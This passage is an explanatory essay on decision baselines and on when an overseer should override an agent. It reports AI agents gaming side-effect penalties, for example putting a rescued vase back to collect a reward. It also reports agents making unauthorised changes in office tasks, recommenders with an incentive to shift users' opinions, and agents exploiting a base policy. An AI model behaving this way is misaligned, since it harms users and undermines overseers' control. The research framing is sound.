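p × EV(nil/can-try-A) + (1 − p) × EV(nil/can't-try-A)

The last terms are the same, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves Pollock's formula.

The formula assumes that an agent who can't do A will do nothing. An evaluator who fails to intervene leaves the system as it was, so the right comparison is with the system left alone. Suppose the administrator can order a perfect diagnostic test, which would raise the chance of recovery to 0.80, but the supplier has only an even chance of delivering it. A training course would certainly raise the chance to 0.76. If the test doesn't arrive, the physician will carry on as usual, and the chance of recovery will be 0.74. Ordering the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.77, which is better than the course.

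Measured from the baseline of 0.74, the discounted gains are 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 for the test and 0.02 for the course, which correctly ranks the test higher. Measured from 0.5, the chance of recovery if nobody received treatment, the discounted gains are 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 for the test and 0.26 for the course, which wrongly ranks the course higher. The second calculation assumes that the physician would stop treating patients if the test didn't arrive.

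### Baselines for side effects

Researchers in AI safety have also had to decide what doing nothing means. If a designer rewards an AI agent for carrying a box across a room, the agent may break a vase on the way because nothing in its reward counts against doing so. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave undisturbed, so some researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

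r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′, and β scales the penalty. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With two of the three distance measures tested, it took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have been an irreversible change. Comparisons with the present can also mislead human evaluators. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* gives the example of comparing illness from air pollution ten years after a road is built with illness today. The difference would include the effects of changes in the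 vehicles people drive, which would have happened even without the road.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken in the baseline, so saving it created a lasting difference. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back.

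A third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing only at the latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To detect delayed effects, the comparison also covers what would happen later if the agent did nothing more after either choice. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a remaining problem. Suppose an agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. If the agent did nothing more, the car would hit the pedestrian, so the agent receives a penalty when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is what happens by default, so braking wouldn't avoid any further penalty.

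The post suggests going back to inaction from the start as the baseline and changing the reward for the task. If the agent is rewarded for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it, the agent no longer benefits from putting the vase back.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether a baseline should be given a value, since it is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes what ought not to. Vika replied that the baseline is meant to show "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is used to exclude effects that the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while the agent is switched off, their death doesn't count as part of the agent's impact.

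Antecedent expected utility also describes what is likely, not what is right, but it has a different use from the baseline in a side-effect penalty. The penalty measures how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline, and some versions penalise improvements as well as damage. An evaluator comparing expected utilities would count an improvement in the agent's favour.

The null act can also be a poor baseline for an agent that has to keep acting. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing while driving on a winding road leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect compared with that outcome. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but that it is hard to define one like this without referring to the task.

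### What followed

Researchers still use inaction as a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each act with doing nothing at that step and penalises only harmful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method that penalises acts for changing how well an agent could pursue other goals. It adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent runs, rather than keeping it fixed, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur.

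If an AI agent's operator can choose what counts as doing nothing, they may choose whatever makes the agent's acts look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this in a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents. A contract specifies in advance what counts as doing nothing (the "null act"), and the operator can't change it after seeing the price.

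A penalty may also teach an agent to do nothing, since this is often the easiest way to avoid the penalty. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". In its tests, agents that received a penalty but no reward for finishing the task ended with a success rate of zero in every run. It recommends penalising specific bad acts, not a lack of progress, and keeping the reward for the task as the main incentive.

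Another approach replaces inaction with the behaviour of a familiar agent, known as a base policy. This suits tasks like driving, where a familiar driver would follow the road. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a common version, which penalises a new agent for behaving too differently from the base policy. But if the base policy carefully imitates a trusted person, it gives some probability to acts the person would never choose, because it is uncertain what the person would do in new situations. The new agent can exploit this by choosing those acts more often while staying close to the base policy. The limit on how far it may depart from the base policy must therefore be tight, and can loosen only very slowly as training data increases.

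For an AI agent that works in an office, the important question may be what its user has authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counted the changes they made without authorisation. It found such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs where the agent achieved the user's goal. This test doesn't measure whether the agent's work was better than leaving the files alone, because an unauthorised change can be harmless or even useful, and changes the user has authorised can still be very different from doing nothing.

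Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to expected value. Their "baseline value" is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. People continue to act, so this is the value of leaving the world alone, from the point of view of a designer deciding whether to deploy. Anything below it is detrimental. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so they add a second reference point to measure how bad the result is. This "orthogonal value" is the expected value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, it might be the value of a world made of random blocks, in place of a city that someone has spent years building. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

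V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In a small simulated world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on to make. If an agent achieves a value of 6, the result is better than freezing the world in its starting state but worse than not deploying the agent. The agent loses 1.8 of the 7.8 between the baseline and orthogonal values, so its degree of catastrophe is about 0.23.

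Once the agent is running, leaving it alone has a value of 6, not 7.8. A repair that raised its performance to 7 would be an improvement. But if switching the agent off would restore the original 7.8, that would be better than repairing it.

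## Can leaving an agent alone beat every available intervention?

It can, if the agent knows something the evaluator doesn't. The hospital administrator can order the physician to treat everyone or no one, and either order lowers the chance of recovery from 0.74 to 0.5. But agents can also respond to what they observe in ways that harm them, and then choosing their acts at random would be better.

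### The value of setting a variable

To find out what it would be worth to set a variable X in an influence diagram, calculate the expected utility of setting X to each of its values, take the highest, and subtract the expected utility with X left alone:

maxₓ E[u | do(x)] − E[u]

*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 1994) calls this kind of difference the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman call it the value of do, and use "value of control" for when any rule for setting X is allowed. Their terms are more useful here because the value of do can be negative when the value of control is positive.

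In Ezawa's example, a space agency can send a lander to Mars or Venus, and the mission has a 60% chance of success either way. Mars is worth 50 if the mission succeeds and 10 if it fails, while Venus is worth 100 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. The expected values are 34 for Mars and 56 for Venus, so the agency chooses Venus. If the agency could guarantee success, it would still choose Venus and get 100, so the guarantee is worth 44.

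The value of do can't be negative for a variable with no causes in the model, such as the success of this mission. The proof has three steps:

1. If nothing influences X, then setting X to x has the same effect on the probabilities of everything else as learning that X is x. So E[u | do(x)] = E[u | x].
2. The baseline is the average of the conditional expected utilities, so E[u] = Σₓ P(x) E[u | x] = Σₓ P(x) E[u | do(x)].
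3. An average can't be greater than the largest number in it, so E[u] is no greater than the largest E[u | do(x)].

If someone makes a later decision knowing the value of X, as the agency would if it knew the mission's result in advance, the average in step 2 can only rise. The agency's average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, above the baseline of 56. The proof assumes that the model hasn't left out a common cause of X and the outcome.

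Shachter and Heckerman show that a variable with causes can also satisfy step 1, provided that its causes affect utility only through that variable. In their example, exposure to a disease causes infection, which affects health. Someone who knows whether a person is infected learns nothing more about their health from the exposure. Preventing an infection therefore has the same expected result as learning that there isn't one.

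### Overriding an informed choice

The physician's choice of treatment doesn't satisfy step 1 because a patient's type influences whether the physician treats them and also directly influences their recovery. Setting treatment at its best value gives 0.5, so the value of do is 0.5 − 0.74 = −0.24.

Ezawa's method would miss this loss because it calculates the effect of controlling a variable as if the variable had only been observed. It would compare the baseline with E[u | treat], which is also 0.74, and give a value of zero. Because the baseline is an average of the conditional figures, the method can never give a negative value, and an evaluator who used it would never find that leaving an agent alone was best.

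Having information doesn't always make an agent worth leaving alone. Leaving the agent alone beats every blanket order only if the baseline exceeds the value of the best act. For the physician, both acts are worth the status quo value of 0.5, so any useful information is enough. Suppose instead that 80% of patients are type A. Treating everyone would then cure 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A physician who identifies each type correctly 90% of the time still achieves 74%, but one who is right only 70% of the time achieves 62%. The administrator should overrule the second physician, even though that physician knows more about each patient.

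### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a case in which overriding people's choices helps them. A casino has two models of slot machine. It discovers that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. The casino installs machines that can sense whether a player is drunk, and sets the chance of winning as follows:

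| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (chosen) | 50% | 40% | 20% (chosen) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (chosen) | 20% (chosen) | 40% |

The four situations are equally likely, and in each the gambler chooses the machine that pays less often. Gamblers left alone therefore win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time.

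The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. To check, state inspectors recruit players from the casino floor and pay them to play a random machine. Machine 1 pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the value of do is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. It makes no difference which machine an outsider assigns, because the benefit comes from breaking the link between the gamblers' habits and the payouts. (A rule that takes account of which machine the gambler was about to play can do better still, as the next section explains.)

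### What a trial of the acts leaves out

An observer on the casino floor learns how often people win on the machines they choose, which is E[u | a] for each machine. Averaging over all the players gives the baseline. The inspectors run a randomised trial, so they learn how often people win on the machines they are assigned, which is E[u | do(a)].

The trial can't show whether assigning machines is better than letting players choose, because it contains no information about what they would have chosen. Suppose the gamblers had the opposite habits and always chose the machine that paid more often. They would win 45% of the time, and assigning machines at random would make them worse off. But the inspectors would still find a 30% win rate for each machine.

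Such a trial puts only loose limits on the baseline. Suppose machine 1 pays out to a fraction p₁ of the players assigned to it and machine 2 to a fraction p₂. Someone who chooses freely can win only if at least one machine would have paid out to them, so the baseline is at most p₁ + p₂. They are certain to win if both machines would have paid out, so the baseline is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For the casino, the baseline could be anything from 0 to 60%. In a trial of the physician's treatment, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients would recover, so the baseline could be anything from 0 to 100%.

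A trial can measure the baseline directly if it includes a third group whose members choose for themselves. Otherwise, the evaluator can combine the trial with ordinary records if both describe the same kind of people in the same conditions. The inspectors' results can be compared with the observer's because the inspectors recruited their players from the casino floor.

Ordinary records can mislead on their own as well. Bareinboim and colleagues give a second set of payouts, with these results:

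| | Win rate of players who choose it | Win rate of players assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 40% | 35% |
| Machine 2 | 15% | 37.5% |

Half the players choose each machine, so the baseline is 27.5%. Someone who relied on the first column would send everyone to machine 1 and expect them to win 40% of the time. The players would actually win 35% of the time, which is more than the baseline but less than they would win on machine 2.

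The problem also affects computer programs that learn by trial and error. Bareinboim and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms on the first pair of machines, and none chose the better machine more than half the time. The algorithms did not use the players' inclinations, so they could learn only what the inspectors had learned.

### Changing the rule instead of the act

Everitt and colleagues treat a hard intervention, such as a blanket order, as the special case of a soft intervention in which the new rule ignores its inputs and always gives the same result. The administrator's possible interventions compare as follows:

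| Intervention | Kind | Chance of recovery | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, or treat no one | Hard | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | Soft | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Treat only patients who seem to be type B | Soft | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| Treat only patients who seem to be type A | Soft | 0.74 | 0 |
| Give the physician a perfect test | Soft, on the diagnosis | 0.80 | +0.06 |

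Soft interventions can be worse than hard ones, as the third row shows. But the best soft intervention on a variable is never worse than leaving it alone, because the existing rule is one of the possible rules. The value of control in Shachter and Heckerman's sense therefore can't be negative. For the physician's treatment decision, this value is zero, since the physician already uses the best rule for the information available. An administrator who can't see the diagnosis can follow that rule only by leaving the decision to the physician.

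Improving an agent's information is often better than overriding its choice. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a business that uses a forecast of demand to decide how much to stock. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be high or low, and the business earns 10 if its stock matches demand and nothing otherwise. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, it can expect to earn 8. Forcing the forecast to read "high" reduces this to 5, because the forecast no longer contains any information about demand, so the value of do is −3. A perfect forecast would raise it to 10, so the value of control is +2. Shachter and Heckerman put the value of do at zero in their example, which is right if it means the most the business would pay for the intervention, since the business can decline one that makes things worse.

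Not all extra information is useful. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. Updating the tracker's software could improve the recommendations by making the step count more accurate. The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which another program calculates from the step count alone. Improving that estimate would not improve the recommendations, because the system already has the step count.

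### Control incentives

An agent may also benefit from influencing other variables. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a control incentive by comparing the agent's utility with "the baseline utility attained without an intervention". In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. This decision affects attendance, which affects the results.

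Suppose the average mark is 50, plus 40 times the fraction of students who attend, plus 5 if the lecture is online. Attendance is 0.8 if the lecture is in person only and 0.5 if it is also online. The average mark is then 82 in person and 75 online, so the lecturer keeps the lecture in person. To test for a control incentive on attendance, we keep the lecture in person but change attendance to 0.5, as if the lecture were online. The average mark would then be 50 + 40 × 0.5 = 70, which differs from the baseline of 82, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance.

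The lecturer has no control incentive on students' illnesses. The value of control over illness is positive, because fewer illnesses would raise attendance and marks, but putting a lecture online doesn't change who gets ill. Carey and colleagues prove that a control incentive is possible only if a chain of causes leads from the decision to the variable and from there to the agent's utility.

This baseline assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, so it isn't always the antecedent expected utility. If the lecturer actually puts half of the lectures online, an outsider should expect an average mark of 78.5, not 82. A change that raised the average to 80 would improve on what the lecturer is likely to do, but not on the best they could do. Everitt and colleagues also assume an optimal policy when they define the value of control.

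Control incentives can help an evaluator see what leaving an agent alone would involve. Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change those opinions. An evaluator who assumed the user's opinions would stay the same would get the baseline wrong. The designers could remove the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

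### Predicting an outcome and improving it

To improve on the baseline, an evaluator has to know which intervention will help, not just how things are likely to turn out. Liu and colleagues measure the usefulness of information by its "action value", the net gain over the baseline from acting on it as well as possible:

E[u(Y) after the best action] − E[u(Y)] − E[cost of the action]

Here Y is the outcome, and the planner can always choose to do nothing. In the case described earlier, students stay in college only if they have time to study and have grasped the prerequisites, and each condition fails independently with probability 0.25. The planner can repair one condition per student. The table gives the action value of three pieces of information at different costs:

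| Cost of a repair | Who will drop out | Who has time to study | Who has time but lacks the prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.094 |

Knowing who will drop out is the least useful of the three at every cost shown, although it predicts the outcome perfectly. When a repair costs 0.5, a planner who knows only this should leave every student alone. Of the students who will drop out, three in seven lack only time, three in seven lack only the prerequisites, and one in seven lacks both. Repairing one condition therefore saves a student with probability 3/7, or about 0.43, which is less than the cost. A planner who knows which students have time but lack the prerequisites can tutor those students, and the tutoring is certain to work.

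Liu and colleagues consider outcomes that are either good or bad and depend on conditions that are also either good or bad. They prove that if all actions cost the same, predicting the outcome has the highest possible action value only if a single action would always secure a good outcome. Otherwise, even the best action for people with a predicted bad outcome will fail for some of them, and the money spent on those people will be wasted. A measurement that identified only the people the action would help would bring the same benefit for less money.

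This comparison includes every imaginable measurement, many of which may be impossible in practice. A college may have no way to find out which students tutoring would keep from dropping out, and then a prediction of who will drop out may still be the most useful information it can get. But the result explains how an evaluator can forecast the baseline accurately and still have no good way to improve on it.

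### Agents that adapt

The calculations so far assume that other people don't change their behaviour in response to an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if they do. In its "causal games", an intervention can come after the agents have chosen their policies, so they can't respond to it. It can also come before, so they know about it and choose their policies accordingly. Whether they can respond depends on what they know when they choose, not on who moves first.

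In their example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker went to university, but not on whether they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

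Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the worker never goes to university and always gets a job, which gives a utility of 5. In the second, lazy workers never go and hard workers go half the time, which gives an average utility of 4. In the third, the worker always goes and always gets a job, which gives an average utility of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

Now suppose that an outsider forces the worker to go to university:

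| What the worker normally does | Left alone | Forced to go, firm unaware | Forced to go, firm aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sometimes goes, if hard-working | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always goes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the firm normally never sees a graduate, so its system could have any rule for graduates. If it rejects them, the worker pays for university and gets no job, so their average utility is −1.5. If the firm knows that everyone now has to go to university, it learns nothing about the worker from a degree. It then hires the worker, because hiring gives it an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and rejecting gives −0.5. The same intervention lowers the worker's average utility by 6.5 if the firm is unaware of it and rejects graduates, and by 1.5 if the firm adapts.

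A small pilot can be a poor guide to a large programme. If an evaluator sends only a few workers to university, the firm has no reason to change its hiring rule, so the pilot measures the effect of university without that change. Sending every worker would give the firm a reason to change the rule.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends the worker to university with probability 0.5. If the firm knows about the lottery, it hires everyone, and the worker's average utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. This is more than the worker gets when left alone in the second and third equilibria, but less than in the first. The evaluator therefore has to know which equilibrium the worker and the firm are in before deciding whether to introduce the lottery.

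Sometimes only one of the agents knows about an intervention. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases and show that a reward can then make matters worse. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, can each cooperate with the other or defect. They get 1 year each in prison if both cooperate and 2 years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 5 years. Left alone, both defect and serve 4 years in total.

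Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Bob still defects. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the expected combined sentence is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years, half a year more than if the authorities had left the rules alone. This result depends on Alice being willing to risk a longer sentence with nothing to gain. If Bob cooperates, she goes free either way, and if he defects, cooperating adds three years to her sentence.

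## Can an overseer guarantee doing no worse than leaving the agent alone?

In theory, an overseer, meaning an evaluator with the power to intervene, can guarantee doing no worse than leaving the agent alone just by keeping "let the agent do what it intends" among the rules it considers for setting the agent's act. The best of those rules can't be worse than leaving the act alone, because leaving it alone is one of them.

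Researchers do not always include this rule. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits*, count doing nothing as an option and give an example where it is worth 1, while forcing a variable to either of its values is worth 0.5. But Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, point out that some earlier safety guarantees compare an algorithm only with rules that use recorded information. This excludes a physician who responds to something nobody records. If the records don't show what type a patient seems to have, the best rule that uses only the records is worth 0.5, so an algorithm could meet the guarantee and still do much worse than the physician. A guarantee of doing no worse than never treating anyone is weak for the same reason.

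An overseer can meet the stronger guarantee by never intervening. To improve on the baseline, the overseer needs a rule that uses what the agent knows.

### Intended acts as information

In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) define an agent's intent as the act it has chosen but not yet carried out. An overseer who asks for the agent's intent learns something about what influenced the choice.

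Patients recover 74% of the time if the physician's choice stands and 26% of the time if the administrator reverses it, whether or not the physician intends to treat. The administrator should therefore let the choice stand.

In the greedy casino, gamblers choose the machine that pays less often, so the overseer should send everyone to the machine they did not intend to play, and can do this without knowing who is drunk. Players about to play machine 1 are either sober with no lights blinking or drunk with lights blinking. Machine 1 pays them 10% or 20% of the time, an average of 15%, while machine 2 would pay 50% or 40%, an average of 45%. Players about to play machine 2 would likewise win an average of 15% of the time on that machine and 45% on the other. Switching everyone therefore raises the win rate from 15% to 45%, compared with 30% if players are assigned a machine at random.

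Bareinboim and colleagues show that, with two acts, the overseer can work this out from a trial and ordinary records, without ever having tried the reversal. Call the acts a and b. The people assigned a in a trial include some who intended a and some who intended b, so

E[u | do(a)] = P(a) E[u | a] + P(b) E[u | do(a), intended b]

The left side of the equation comes from the trial, and every figure on the right except the last comes from the records. For machine 1, the equation is 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45, where 0.45 is calculated from the other figures.

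Subtracting the baseline from both sides gives

E[u | do(a)] − E[u] = P(b) × (E[u | do(a), intended b] − E[u | b])

Switching people from b to a therefore helps those who intended b exactly when ordering everyone to do a would beat the baseline. If the baseline is at least as high as both blanket orders, the overseer should follow the agent's intentions. If it is below both, the overseer should always do the opposite. If it lies between them, the overseer should impose the better act on everyone.

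| Case | Baseline | Blanket orders | Best rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician who is right 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.50 and 0.50 | Follow | 0.74 |
| Physician who is right 70% of the time, with 80% of patients type A | 0.62 | 0.68 and 0.32 | Treat everyone | 0.68 |
| Casino, first set of payouts | 0.15 | 0.30 and 0.30 | Reverse | 0.45 |
| Casino, second set of payouts | 0.275 | 0.35 and 0.375 | Reverse | 0.45 |

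The value of always doing the opposite of what each person would have chosen equals the sum of the values of the two orders minus the baseline, because each person has two possible results, one from the choice they would have made and one from the other choice.

Bareinboim and colleagues also built this reasoning into a learning algorithm. In the first casino, a standard algorithm that ignored players' intentions won about 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays than someone who always knew the better machine. An algorithm that used intentions but not the records of past players won 11 fewer times, and one that used both won about 1 fewer.

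With more than two acts, a trial and ordinary records are not enough. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim describe a casino with four machines, where players left alone win 20% of the time and players assigned at random win 40%. These figures imply that a given machine would pay out about 47% of the time, on average, for people who intended to play a different one, but they don't show which of those people would do best on it. The solution is to interrupt players, ask which machine they intend to play, and run a separate randomised trial for each answer. For every intention, some machine pays 60% of the time.

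### Superoptimal regimes

Overseers usually have some records about each case. Let L stand for a patient's recorded features, A for the treatment the doctor intends, and Yᵃ for the outcome if the patient receives treatment a. An ordinary optimal regime chooses a to maximise E[Yᵃ | L]. Stensrud and colleagues call a regime "superoptimal" if it chooses a to maximise E[Yᵃ | L, A]. On average, it does at least as well as both the ordinary regime and the baseline, because the overseer could ignore the doctor's intention and use the ordinary regime, or always follow the intention and match the baseline. With two treatments, the three possibilities above apply separately to each group of patients with the same recorded features.

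Intentions help only if they reflect something relevant that is missing from the records. If nothing relevant is missing, the two regimes are identical. A doctor who claims to have relevant information that the algorithm lacks therefore denies an assumption that researchers often make when estimating optimal regimes from ordinary records.

If the best rule is to do the opposite of what an expert intends, something has probably gone wrong with the expert's practice. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who noticed that women admitted to elite teaching wards died more often of puerperal fever. Sending those women elsewhere would have saved lives. But Semmelweis traced the deaths to doctors who came from autopsies with unwashed hands, and handwashing was a better remedy.

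To estimate a superoptimal regime for two treatments from ordinary records, an analyst needs three conditions to hold:

1. Patients who choose a treatment fare as they would if someone had assigned it to them (consistency).
2. Every group with the same recorded features includes some patients who receive each treatment (positivity).
3. The analyst can work out the average result of assigning each treatment to the whole group.

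The third condition is the hardest to meet. A randomised trial on the same kind of patients would meet it. An instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by influencing which treatment people receive, can also meet it under further assumptions. Estimating the value of an ordinary optimal regime requires the same three conditions, so estimating the value of the superoptimal regime requires no extra assumptions. To use the superoptimal regime on new patients, though, the overseer also needs doctors to state what they would really have done.

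Sometimes the data show what to do for people with one intention but not for people with the other. In northern Sumatra, researchers offered vitamin A for preschool children in some of 450 villages and nothing in the rest. Stensrud and colleagues calculate that vitamin A raised one-year survival by 0.32 percentage points among children who would take it when offered. Among children who would not, the effect of making them take it could range from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 0.69. An overseer can keep the guarantee by letting the first group take the supplement and leaving the second group alone, without having to guess the effect in the second group.

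Even without a trial, an overseer can limit the possible damage by staying close to what the agent would do. Suppose the administrator has only records of the physician's results and replaces the physician with a lottery that treats half the patients. Half the patients get what the physician would have given them, and 74% of those recover. The records don't show how the other half would do, so the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 37% to 87%. If the administrator instead follows the physician but does the opposite in a random 2% of cases, the rate must lie between 72.5% and 74.5%. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (Levis, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference holds generally. If a rule depends on what the agent would have chosen, the uncertainty about its effect can shrink to zero as the rule approaches current practice.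 The effect of a rule that only matches how often people receive each treatment stays uncertain, because the rule breaks the link between treatments and unrecorded facts.

### One deviation or a new policy

When decisions follow one another, an act can change what later acts achieve. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use three quantities to keep track of this. They give later rewards less weight, but the definitions are simpler if we just add up utilities:

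- V(s) is the expected total utility from state s onwards if the agent continues its present policy.
- Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent does a once and then returns to its present policy.
- The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the baseline from s onwards, and the advantage is how much a single deviation adds to it.

Suppose a pupil takes an easy course for two terms and skims the notes throughout, which is worth 4 in total. The pupil could move to a harder course.

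| Plan | This term | Next term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the easy course | | | 4 |
| Move, and keep skimming | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Move, and then revise thoroughly | 1 | 6 | 7 |

V is 4 and Q for moving is 3, so moving has an advantage of −1. A teacher who considered only the move would advise against it. But if the pupil also changes how they study, making both changes is worth 3 more than the baseline.

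The performance difference lemma explains the 3. It states that the gain from a new policy is the expected sum of the advantages of the acts it chooses, in the states it leads to, with each advantage measured against the old policy:

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E_new[Σₜ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, A_old is the advantage, and E_new is an average over what happens under the new policy. For the pupil, moving contributes −1 and revising in the harder course contributes 6 − 2 = 4.

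*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. On average, an act's advantage is the utility it brings now, plus V_old of the next state, minus V_old of the present state. When we add up the advantages, each intermediate V_old is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the new policy's total utility minus V_old of the starting state. For the pupil, the sum is (1 + 2 − 4) + (6 + 0 − 2) = 7 − 4.

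*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a reversed version of the lemma, which follows the old policy's path and values each change as if the new policy were followed afterwards. In this version, the teacher values moving at 7 from the start, and the whole gain of 3 appears in the first step.

The policy improvement theorem follows from the lemma. If the new policy's act has an advantage of at least zero in every state, the sum can't be negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting point. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a summary of the result in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also starts a direct proof. Following the new policy for one step and then the old one is no worse than following the old one throughout. For the same reason, following the new policy for two steps before returning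 to the old one is no worse than following it for one, and so on until the new policy makes every choice.

The theorem gives an overseer a safe way to change an agent's policy, but it does not cover every good change. The pupil's new policy fails the theorem's condition because moving has a negative advantage. Policy iteration still finds this policy by improving the act in every state, recalculating the values and repeating. The first round changes the act in the harder course to revising. V at the start is still 4, because the pupil stays in the easy course. But moving is now worth 1 + 6 = 7, so the second round changes the act at the start to moving.

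Both results assume that the state includes everything relevant that the agent responds to. The administrator can't see which type a patient seems to have. If the state is simply "a patient", V is 0.74 and Q is 0.5 for each treatment, so both advantages are −0.24. The lemma would then imply that the physician's policy is 0.24 worse than itself.

### Following the agent until it pays to switch

An overseer could deal with this problem by asking what the physician intends to do before every decision in a course of treatment. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that this would work for long. If an algorithm makes the decisions, physicians have little reason to think hard about what they would have done, and those who have often been overruled may not report their intentions reliably.

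Their alternative, an initiation regime, needs no intentions after the first time it overrules the physician:

1. At each decision, the regime looks at the patient's recorded history and the physician's intended treatment.
2. If it accepts the intended treatment, the physician remains in charge until the next decision.
3. If it chooses something else, the algorithm takes over for good. From then on it uses new records as they come in, together with the intentions it had already collected.

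Different patients can switch at different times. The analyst finds the best regime by working backwards from the last decision, comparing the value of switching now with the value of following the physician and perhaps switching later.

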